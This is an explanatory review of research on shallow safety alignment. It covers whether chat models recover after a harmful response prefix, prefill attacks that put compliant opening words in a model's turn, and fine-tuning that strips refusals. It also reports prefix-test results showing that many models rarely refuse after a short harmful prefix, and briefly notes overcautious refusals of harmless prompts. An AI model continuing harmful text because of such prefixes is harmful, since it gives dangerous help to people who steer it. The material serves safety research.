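# Whether language models recover after starting a harmful response, and how far safety training reaches beyond the prefixes it was trained on

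## How a response is built, and what it means to recover from a harmful start

A large language model writes its response one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the response begins by complying with a request the model should decline, that opening therefore affects what the model writes next. *Recovery*, which some researchers call self-correction or course-correction, means that the model then switches to a refusal or a safe answer instead of continuing to comply.

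Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the models usually do so from the first word. A response can still start harmfully by chance, because of how the user phrased the request, or, in some systems, because another person wrote the opening and had the model continue it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that models answer billions of queries a day, so even rare unsafe behaviour will occur somewhere. Avoiding harmful openings and recovering from them are different abilities, and researchers have to measure them differently.

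### One token at a time

The unit of writing is the *token*, a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token goes onto the end of the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

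If a model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.5 as its first token, and gives an exclamation mark a probability of 0.8 after "Hello", the opening "Hello!" has a probability of 0.4. Recovery depends on the text that each probability is conditioned on. When the model generates its tenth token, that text includes the user's question and the first nine tokens, which the model cannot delete in ordinary generation. The probabilities for the tenth token are the same whether the model or someone else wrote those nine.

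The French developer Mistral gives a harmless example in *Prefix Use Cases*, a guide for programmers. When a user writes "Hi there!", the model replies with a greeting and an offer of help. When the programmer fixes the first words of the reply to the same message as "I'm kind", the model continues, "and new here, so please bear with me if I make any mistakes." Nothing in the user's message suggests a nervous beginner, but the two fixed words made this a likely way to finish the sentence.

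### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is the *base model*, which plausibly continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to decline requests.

*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next. Developers collect example conversations with good responses, many of them written by people, and adjust the model to raise the probability of each token in those responses. The model predicts each token from the example's own earlier tokens, so this stage trains it only to continue the kinds of text that the examples contain.

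In *preference training*, people or another model judge which of two responses is better, and training shifts the language model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs.

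*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own output. The model writes a response, some procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An opening that the model almost never produces therefore gets almost no training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report that current safety training typically combines supervised fine-tuning with preference-based methods, and they find that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

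### Choosing the next token

Once the model has assigned a probability to every token, the system still has to choose which one to write. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature $\tau$, the system raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.9 and with something else with probability 0.1. At temperature 0.5, those probabilities become roughly 0.988 and 0.012, so the less likely opening is about one-eighth as likely as before, although the model itself is the same.

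As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding gives one response per prompt, and that response doesn't show how much more probable the chosen tokens were than the alternatives. A model that opens with a refusal 60% of the time when sampled and one that does so 99.99% of the time can produce the same greedy refusal.

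In practice even greedy decoding can vary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns programmers that results at temperature 0.0 are not fully deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. This usually has no effect on the output, but where two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, small rounding differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought and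 changed the accuracy of the final answers. No one was trying to steer these models, so the result shows how much an early token can affect the rest of a response even without an attack.

*Repeated sampling* means drawing many responses to the same prompt under the same settings and counting how often a given outcome occurs. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0 from each of five safety-trained models. They found harmful responses to many requests that the same models had handled safely in a single greedy response.

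### Prefix, prefill and depth

A *prefix* is the part of a response that already exists when the model chooses its next token, so a response has as many prefixes as tokens. A *harmful prefix* is one that has begun to comply with a request the model should decline. A prefix is *on-policy* if the tested model produced it and *off-policy* if another model or a person did. A *prefill* is a prefix that someone else wrote and placed in the model's turn as if the model had produced it.

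In a *prefix test*, the experimenter prefills the response with a harmful prefix, lets the model continue, and records whether it recovers. The *depth* of the test is the number of response tokens in the prefix. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, $h$ is a complete harmful response to the request $x$, $h_{\leq k}$ is its first $k$ tokens, and $h_{>k}$ is the rest. A test at depth $k$ samples a continuation from the model given $x$ and $h_{\leq k}$.

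Recovery also achieves less the later it happens in a response. A model that starts refusing after five tokens has revealed almost nothing, but after several hundred it may already have written much of what it should have withheld, and refusing does not remove that text.

Qi and colleagues introduced two terms that much of the later work uses. *Shallow safety alignment* is safety training that changes the base model's behaviour mainly over the first few response tokens. They contrast it with *deep safety alignment*, in which the model can recover from a harmful prefix. The two are not exact opposites, because the first describes where training has changed the model and the second describes something the model can do. Researchers measure the change by comparing the trained model with its base model at each token position, usually with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability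 distribution is from another. Training could in principle change the later tokens a lot without producing any refusals there, so a large divergence at depth 50 is a reason to expect recovery, but a prefix test is still needed to check for it.

The paper's formal aim for deep alignment has a similar gap. The aim is to keep $p(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\leq k})$, the probability of one particular continuation, low for every $k$, or at least up to a large $k$. But any specific long text has a low probability, and a model that doesn't produce this one could still write another that does the same harm. Prefix tests avoid this problem by sampling whole continuations and passing them to a *judge*, a model or a rule that labels each response as harmful or safe.

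### Why developers offered prefilling

Anthropic's early guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended that customers write the start of the model's answer to steer it towards a topic, fix its format or keep the model in character during role-play. The guide's main example asks for a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The programmer supplies an opening brace as the start of the reply. The model continues with the data, since that is what most naturally follows a brace, and skips the introductory sentence that would have made the output unreadable to a program.

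Mistral's guide also reports that a first line in French kept a model answering in French when written instructions had not reliably done so, and that a three-word prefix could replace a paragraph of instructions and save the cost of processing it. It suggests opening replies with a promise to answer carefully and respectfully, as a safeguard against users who try to talk the model out of its instructions. Other companies offer the same function. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* illustrates it with a sentence about spring for the model to finish. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a test version that lets a programmer supply the beginning of the model's chain of thought as well as of its answer.

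Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. According to its *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject a request that ends with a partly written reply, while earlier models still accept one. Anthropic says newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and does not mention safety. The same page lists getting past unnecessary refusals as one of the ways customers had used prefills. Those customers wanted legitimate answers from an overcautious model, but their workaround relied on the fact that a few words of compliance at the start can displace a refusal the model would otherwise have given, which is also what worries safety researchers.

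Because of the withdrawal, outside researchers can no longer run the simplest kind of prefix test on the newest Claude models through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes a restriction on sampling settings. Researchers can still test models with openly published weights, because whoever runs such a model controls the text it continues.

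### Starting, continuing and completing

Discussions of harmful responses tend to run together three quantities. The *start rate* is the probability that the model begins a harmful answer to a given request. The *continuation rate* is the probability that it carries on to a full violation once it has begun. The *violation rate* is the probability that an ordinarily sampled response ends up breaking the safety policy. Since a response cannot complete a harmful answer without beginning one, the three stand in a simple relation:

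$$\text{violation rate} = \text{start rate} \times \text{continuation rate}$$

Two hypothetical models show why the distinction matters. The first begins a harmful answer in one of every 10,000 responses and continues it 90% of the time. The second begins one in nine of every 10,000 responses and continues it 10% of the time. Both have a violation rate of 9 in 100,000, so anyone who only counts violations in ordinary samples will rate them equally safe. But when each is given a harmful prefix of the kind it writes itself, the first completes the harmful answer nine times as often as the second.

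Qi and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful response's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The probability of the full response is the product of the two, which is zero, so the model will never produce it by itself. But if someone supplies the first token, the model is certain to finish the response.

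The violation rate is the easiest of the three to define precisely. Angell and colleagues define it for a single request as the probability that the judge labels a sampled response "harmful". Their judge scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A response that gives part of an answer and then refuses could fall on either side of that cut-off, so the choice of cut-off partly determines what counts as a recovery.

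The continuation rate is harder to measure because it has no single value. It depends on depth, since a model may recover easily after three tokens and hardly ever after a hundred. It also depends on which prefixes are averaged. The equation above uses the harmful prefixes that the model itself produces, weighted by how often it produces them. In a prefix test, the experimenter chooses the prefixes and so sets the weights. If the prefixes come from another model, in a style the tested model never produces, the test measures how the model responds to foreign text. The resulting rate may be higher or lower than the rate for the model's own harmful prefixes, so multiplying it by a start rate from ordinary samples may not give the true violation rate.

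Experiments are needed to show how close the continuation rate comes to one. Xiangyu Qi, the lead author of the paper on shallow alignment, told Princeton's news service, "If the model's initial response is bad, then the whole answer will be bad" (O'Regan, 2025, *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*). The remark is better read as a description of models that haven't been trained to recover, since Qi proposes training models to do so. Taken literally, it would mean that no model recovers from any harmful prefix. Experiments can test whether released models turn back after starting a harmful answer, and at what depth they stop doing so.

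Developers can train a model to recover by showing it harmful prefixes followed by refusals, but they can include only a limited selection, and real failures will include openings that nobody thought to write down. A model that recovers from the training prefixes may have learned something general about harmful text, or it may have just learned to recognise those prefixes. Only tests with prefixes of a different kind can distinguish between these explanations.

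Ordinary samples require no artificial prefixes and show the model as its users meet it, but harmful starts are too rare for such samples to settle both questions easily. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) call direct sampling highly inefficient for estimating the probability of rare failures. Recovery is even harder to observe, because it can occur only in responses that began badly. If one response in 10,000 began badly, a million samples would contain about a hundred such responses.

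## Why safety training changes mainly the first tokens

By early 2024, several groups had noticed that fine-tuning changes the start of a response more than the rest. Qi and colleagues applied this observation to safety and made the measurements that later theorists try to explain. Their paper was one of three Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Comparing two models on the same text

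To find out where training had changed a model, Qi and colleagues needed a fixed text on which to compare it with its base model. They took 330 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark covering 11 categories of harm, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both models the request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer $h$, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token:

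$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is the KL divergence at position $k$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Both models receive the same text, so a difference at the thirtieth token can't result from differences in the first twenty-nine.

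The researchers made this comparison for two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each with its chat version. In both cases, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar curve for the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Its divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within the first 20 tokens, so training had still changed the later positions, but less than the first ones.

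These curves reflect everything the developers did to the model after pretraining, including safety training and teaching it to hold a conversation. They would also probably decline somewhat for almost any two language models. At the first token, the models have only the request to go on, so their predictions about what kind of reply should follow may differ. Twenty tokens into a list of instructions, the text already written leaves much less room for their predictions to differ. The curves therefore show where two models differ, but showing that the differences at the start make one of them safe requires other experiments.

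### A refusal opening does most of the work

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to the harmful HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. To test how much of the models' safety came from these few words, Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to the base models and prefilled the replies with a refusal opening. GPT-4 judged the results.

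Without a prefill, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same prefill reduced the rate for base Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. "I apologize" alone left about 14% of answers harmful in both models, presumably because an apology can continue in many ways, while little except a refusal can follow "but I cannot". The two chat models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without any prefill.

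The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it. A developer could therefore make a base model look safe just by raising the probability of a few opening words of refusal. The prefill experiment shows that this is possible, and the divergence curves suggest that real safety training mostly works this way.

Two further experiments tested the importance of the first tokens by trying to undo the safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and its probabilities again changed most at the first tokens. They then ran a similar attack with a training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later tokens much freer to change. Llama gave harmful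 responses 88.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% of the time after the constrained version. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%.

This is better evidence than the curves alone, because the researchers intervened on the opening and the behaviour changed accordingly. But it covers only responses the model starts itself, not what the model does after a harmful prefix.

### The incentive argument

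Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each stage of training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, people who write example replies to harmful requests refuse from the first word, since it would be unnatural to begin giving dangerous instructions and then refuse. These examples raise $p(r \mid x)$, the probability of a refusal $r$ given the request $x$. They don't directly train $p(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$, the probability of the same refusal after $k$ harmful tokens, so any ability to recover would have to be a side effect.

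Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to recover from a harmful start, because it scores the model's own responses, including any that start badly. But once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful prefix, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

A small calculation shows how fast the signal disappears. Suppose a model makes just two choices, whether to begin a harmful answer and whether to carry on with it. If its start rate is $s$ and its continuation rate is $c$, its violation rate is $sc$. Suppose also that training lowers this rate by adjusting the log-odds of each choice, which is roughly the scale on which language models compute their probabilities. The push that each choice receives is the rate at which the violation rate changes as its log-odds change:

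$$\text{push on the opening} = s(1-s)c \qquad \text{push towards recovery} = s\,c(1-c)$$

With a continuation rate of 0.9, the pushes shrink as follows.

| Start rate $s$ | Push on the opening | Push towards recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

When the model starts one response in 1,000 harmfully, training pushes it towards recovery 1/500 as strongly as when it starts one in two that way. A batch of 1,000 sampled responses would contain one harmful start on average, and the model would continue nine out of ten such starts, so most batches would contain no recovery to reward.

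Ordinary training also lowers the continuation rate less when that rate is initially higher. If training follows these pushes in small steps until the start rate has dropped from 50% to 0.1%, the continuation rate falls from 90% to about 71% in one model, but only from 99% to 98.9% in another.

Real models use the same parameters at every position, so training them to open a response safely may also change how they continue it. The prompts also matter, because those that still elicit harmful openings keep providing training signal on how to continue after one.

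The argument doesn't cover direct preference optimization, which trains on stored pairs of responses. If the worse response in a pair is a complete harmful answer, training lowers the probability of that answer's tokens at every position, even if the model would never have written them, so rarity can't explain shallow alignment in this case. Three later theories attribute it to the *gradient*, the calculation that sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the model's parameters.

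### Is a later token harder to learn from?

Bach and colleagues attribute the weak signal from later tokens to their position. They argue that a later token depends on a longer stretch of text, so its signal passes through more computation and becomes diluted. Early tokens also feed into every later prediction, so the parameters that handle them receive adjustments from many positions at once, while a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. On this account, safety training begins to change the later positions but does not finish, which they call incomplete learning.

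To find the unfinished parts, they looked for *base-favoured tokens*, tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. After harmful requests with compliant openings, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 after ordinary requests. Most of the common ones were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and few were harmful in themselves. The counts compare the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so part of the difference may reflect a change between releases.

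In their main experiment, they ran both models side by side and, at each step, lowered the score of every base-favoured token in proportion to the gap between the models. This pushed the output further in the direction that training had already moved it. The intervention reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer after a four-token harmful prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by a point or two.

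So the trained model's probabilities already lean towards safety, at least shortly after a harmful opening, and amplifying that lean is enough to change the outcome. This result calls for some caution because the intervention raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10, several times the normal level. A change that large could stop answers being harmful by making the text disordered, not only by making the model refuse. The benchmarks are mostly multiple choice and might not reveal disordered text.

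None of this shows that gradients fade with position. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its experiments examine the outputs of finished models, and a small change at later positions could have other causes. There are also two reasons to doubt that position is the main cause. First, pretraining uses the same token-by-token objective, and models still learn to predict the later words of a document well. Second, when Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals placed after as many as 100 harmful tokens, 256 such examples were enough to raise the divergence at later positions considerably, so the training signal at that depth was strong enough to have an effect.

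It may matter more that later tokens are easy to predict. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from language models' tendency to continue a text the way it began, which they call *autoregressive consistency*. If a refusal opens with "I cannot", the base model can already predict much of what follows, so training on the rest of the refusal changes the model little.

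When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score has size $1-p$, which falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99. A base model facing a harmful request gives early refusal words a low probability, so those words dominate the first updates.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. They assume that, from some position on, the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as small as one likes. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then less than

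$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its parameters. The same reasoning applies to harmful answers. Once one is under way, its next tokens are also nearly certain, so even a stored pair containing the whole harmful answer gives a weak signal at its later positions. This would close the gap in the incentive argument.

The assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. The researchers measured the probabilities that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to successive tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, so the bound is no tighter than one that holds for any probabilities. A typical late token would still give about half the maximum signal, and a response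 has many more late tokens than early ones.

Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for an exact token in open-ended language, where several wordings can mean the same thing, and they claim support only for a "soft" version of the assumption. That describes the data fairly, but the weaker assumption changes what the theory can explain. If the model's probability is split between two polite ways of continuing a refusal, the late tokens still carry a training signal, but it concerns phrasing. Training could then noticeably change the model's predictions at later positions without making the model better at recovering from a harmful prefix.

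The theorem is also limited because it bounds the total change in the parameters during training and assumes that this allows enough change to fix the opening. It therefore shows that late positions can stay close to the base model, but not that a full course of safety training keeps them there. The theory predicts that a model will also continue harmful text that appears late in a refusal, which the incentive argument doesn't obviously predict. The paper's experiments support this prediction.

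### When later words cannot change the verdict

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way training scores a response. The analysis covers objectives that minimise the expected harm of complete responses while penalising divergence from the base model, as reinforcement learning from human feedback typically does. Each complete response gets a harm score between 0 and 1. Partway through a response, one can ask what score to expect if the model continues from here:

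$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t]$$

This expectation changes with each token. It drops towards 0 if the first word is "Sorry" and rises towards 1 if the model starts listing steps. Young proves that the gradient from position $t$ equals the average covariance between $h_t$ and the *score function*, which describes how the chosen token's probability changes with the parameters. So the model can learn from a token only to the extent that choosing a different one would have changed the expected harm.

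So there may be a point in the response after which nothing the model writes can change the score. Young calls this point the *harm horizon* and shows that the gradient beyond it is exactly zero. More data and better optimisation don't help, because those later positions provide no training signal. On this analysis, a shallowly aligned model is the best solution to the objective the developers set.

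Positions before the horizon can also contribute very unequally. Young defines the *harm information* $I_t$ as the expected variance in $h_t$ caused by the choice of token $t$, and proves that the size of the gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. The values of $I_t$ across a response add up to the total variance in harm. In the two-choice example, with a start rate of 0.5 and a continuation rate of 0.9, the opening accounts for 0.2025 of a total variance of 0.2475, or 82%. This share rises to 98% with a continuation rate of 0.99. If the model always continues, the opening accounts for all the variance and the gradient towards recovery is zero.

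The result is mathematically sound, but how well it applies in practice depends on whether real responses have a harm horizon. The proof requires the early tokens to determine the harm score completely. If a model sometimes recovers, later tokens also affect the score, and some gradient remains at those positions. The scoring rule matters too. If a judge only marks whether the model complied, the first sentence may determine the score. But later tokens can still affect the score if the judge rates answers as less harmful when they are vague or break off early. Young's theorem is therefore best read as showing that a model that never recovers from a harmful prefix gets no signal from this kind of training to start recovering.

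The simplest form of the theory implies that later positions should stay almost identical to the base model, which seems to conflict with the divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured. Young responds in an appendix that all positions share the same parameters, so adjustments meant for the opening also change later probabilities. Young argues that these changes are unrelated to harm, and predicts that a trained model will differ from its base model at late positions but be no more likely to recover there.

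Young reports no experiment on this prediction, but the intervention by Bach and colleagues bears on it. Amplifying the later differences between the two models eliminated nearly all the harmful answers, which should not have happened if those differences had nothing to do with harm. But that experiment prefilled only four tokens, which may be too few to determine whether the response would be harmful. The same intervention after 50 or 100 tokens would be a much better test.

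### How deep training would have to go

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, start from shallow training and ask how much more of it a developer would need. They represent a language model as a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, where some states are refusals and others are ordinary text. Each round of fine-tuning makes the model more likely to stay in a refusal once it has reached one. From this they derive how many rounds are needed to bring the chance of leaving a refusal below a chosen level. In their worked example, 65 rounds bring it below 1%.

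Recovery depends most on the probability that a model moves from ordinary text into a refusal after it has started a harmful answer. This theory controls a different probability, and in the worked example training leaves the probability of that move at 0.2 throughout. The framework also assumes that a model never goes back once it has begun to refuse, but Lyu and colleagues found late failures that contradict this.

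Kao and colleagues tested their ideas on an artificial chain with four states and on three models of roughly 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. In the artificial chain, the chance of leaving a refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 rounds, as predicted. The small Gemma model's average safety score was 0.35 without safety training, 0.42 with refusals at the start of the response, 0.46 with refusals at varying depths, and 0.61 when the researchers also rotated the order of the phrases in the training examples. A one-billion-parameter model judged the responses. The scores suggest that varying the position of the refusal helps somewhat, but they don't test the formula for how deep it should go.

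### Where the explanations differ

All these accounts predict the curve that Qi and colleagues had already found, so the curve isn't evidence for one over another. They also imply that more training examples of the usual kind will do little for recovery. Some of the training has to start the model after a harmful prefix and reward it for recovering, and most of the papers propose a version of this.

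The two explanations make different predictions for cases the original measurements did not cover. If the cause is that harmful prefixes are rare in training, then reinforcement learning that often starts from them should produce recovery without any change to the scoring. Young's theory predicts the same if the model sometimes recovers during this training. But if the model always continues the harmful response, the theory predicts no effect, because every response would get the same score. Young derives a remedy that adds a separate penalty at each position for failing to produce words of refusal. This still requires the base model to give those words some probability, and the penalty must be larger when that probability is lower.

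A refusal that follows a long harmful prefix should be hard to learn if the training signal fades with position, but easy to learn if the signal depends on predictability, because the model does not expect the refusal and an unexpected token gives a large gradient. Qi and colleagues used 256 examples to teach such refusals, which favours the predictability theory.

Of the studies covered here, only Qi and colleagues measured gradients by token position, and they did so while undoing a model's safety training. When they trained the chat model on harmful answers, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model had given the compliant words very low probabilities. Because early position and low probability occurred together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It also trained the model in the opposite direction from safety training. A cleaner test would record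 gradients during safety training itself and compare early and late tokens to which the model gives equal probability.

Harmless requests also help tell the theories apart. The base-favoured tokens that Bach and colleagues counted became less common at later positions after these requests too, falling from 30 to 25. Position and predictability would both produce such a decline, since neither depends on harm. Young's theory concerns only the harm score and gives no particular reason to expect one. The drop is small, and the mismatch between the two models may have affected it, but it suggests that the shallowness of safety training is partly a general effect of fine-tuning.

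The most plausible explanation combines several causes. A base model tends to continue what it has begun, so changing the opening is enough to make the response safe. Training on demonstrations and on the model's own samples then produces this small change, after which harmful prefixes are too rare for the model to learn anything more from them. Qi and colleagues' experiments support the first part of this explanation well, but the second part rests mostly on reasoning about the training objectives, with few direct measurements made during training.

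### What low divergence leaves open

Qi and Bach and their colleagues measured divergence only in versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, and Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters. Developers have since changed their training methods, and current models are far more capable. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements on the leading commercial systems because they require the full next-token probabilities of both the finished model and its base model.

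The measured divergence also depends on the text used for the comparison. Qi and colleagues used answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither of the models being compared had produced the prefixes. A chat model's own harmful answers might contain hesitations or warnings that GPT-3.5 Turbo's lacked, and its probabilities could differ more from the base model's at those places.

Even an accurate curve would not show whether a model can recover. As Young points out, the gradient results show where training pushes the model to change, not where the model behaves safely. A base model might already turn back from some harmful prefixes because people in its training data did so. The trained model could then recover at a late position without differing from the base model there.

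A small divergence at each token can also produce a large difference in behaviour over a whole response, because the model can recover at any token. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, a base model has a 0.1% chance of switching to a refusal and the trained model has a 2% chance. If the models are otherwise identical, the divergence at each position is only about 0.04, less than a tenth of the value that Bach and colleagues measured at late positions. Yet over the next 100 tokens, the base model would switch to a refusal about 10% of the time and the trained model about 87% of the time.

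## Prefix tests of released chat models

Researchers use prefix tests to find out what a model does after a harmful answer has begun, because divergence curves don't establish this. The results depend on where the harmful text comes from, how much of it the model receives, how much of the continuation the experimenter reads, and what counts as a recovery.

### Building a prefix test

Well-trained chat models rarely write long harmful answers. To obtain some, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models until it complied with every request in four benchmarks: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues had also used. Its answers averaged between about 3,600 and 3,800 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

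The researchers ran tests at depths from zero to 2,500 tokens and searched the first 50 tokens of each continuation for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Twenty-five tokens are about 20 English words, or one sentence, and 2,500 tokens fill about four pages. In each benchmark, at least three-quarters of the answers were longer than 2,900 tokens, so even the deepest tests usually stopped before the end of the answer.

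The tested models refused nearly all the AdvBench requests when there was no prefix, so a lower refusal rate at depth 25 must come from the prefix and not from a general willingness to answer. Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests and their 500-token prefixes to separate safety classifiers, which are models built only to flag harmful text. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 91% to 95% of them, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 96% to nearly 100%. A chat model that continued these prefixes was therefore extending text that another model of similar size could recognise as harmful.

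All the prefixes were off-policy, meaning that the tested models did not write them, and the published samples all agree immediately and promise a thorough answer. The tests therefore show how models respond to one confident style of harmful text. Models might recover more easily from a more hesitant answer of their own.

### Results by date of release

Qi and colleagues had already run a shorter version of this test on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. As they supplied more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Xu and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark, C2-Eval, in *Course-Correction*. It gives a model a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, samples several continuations, and counts how many turn away from the harmful answer. The ten popular models they tested differed widely in how often they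 did this.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's gpt-oss, and one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows some of their results alongside the earlier ones, in order of release. Two rows give the rate of harmful continuations, and three give the rate of refusals.

| Model | Released | Tokens supplied | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B chat | 2023, early 2024 | Increasing from zero | Harmful: near 0%, rising to over 50% | Qi and colleagues |
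| Gemma-2-9B chat | June 2024 | 500 | Refusals: 0% to 1.3%, depending on the benchmark | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 4 | Harmful: 47.5% | Bach and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 100 | Refusals: below 25% | Zhang and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 25 | Refusals: below 10% | Zhang and colleagues |

The table shows no sign of progress among open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss two years after Meta released Llama 2, yet gpt-oss rarely refused after a single sentence of harmful text. The average refusal rate across the nine open-weight models fell almost immediately as the prefix grew, and approached zero. Researchers who study prefilling mainly as an attack have also found open-weight models highly vulnerable to it.

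Gemma-2-9B shows most clearly how much a model's caution depends on the start of its answer. The unmodified model refused 14% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words. It was at least ten times as likely to refuse one of these questions as to stop 500 tokens into a harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as a strong example of deep alignment, and it has a degree of deep alignment by definition, since it recovers from some harmful prefixes. But its refusal rate had already dropped below 25% at 100 tokens, and at greater depths it fell to between 0% and 15% on all four benchmarks. The ability to recover thus seems to weaken as the prefix gets longer, and this model lost most of it within the first 100 tokens. Its figures are only loosely comparable with those for gpt-oss because they come from different depths. Release date is also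 only one of several differences between the rows, since the open-weight models were mostly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and each developer trains in its own way.

Claude and gpt-oss can both write a chain of thought before answering, but Anthropic allowed prefilling only when its models' extended thinking was off. The Claude figures must therefore come from tests without a chain of thought. A prefix placed directly in the answer can also make other reasoning models skip that step.

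### Why the first hundred tokens matter so much

In the published examples from Claude Sonnet 4, the model wrote nearly all the detail itself. This counts against the objection that a long prefix already contains the harm and leaves little to refuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, prefixes of 100 to 200 tokens held only generic or placeholder content. In the two printed cases, the supplied text contained little more than an introduction and some headings, and Claude then wrote 941 more tokens in one case and over 4,000 in the other.

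This also shows that depth in tokens is a poor measure of how far a harmful answer has advanced. A hundred tokens may contain only a harmless introduction or the answer's most dangerous step, depending on which part of the answer they come from. Refusal rates fell well before the prefixes contained such steps, when they had established little more than that the answer would comply. That fits the account of shallow alignment. If the rates had fallen only once the prefixes contained dangerous steps, the likely explanation would be that the model treated the damage as done.

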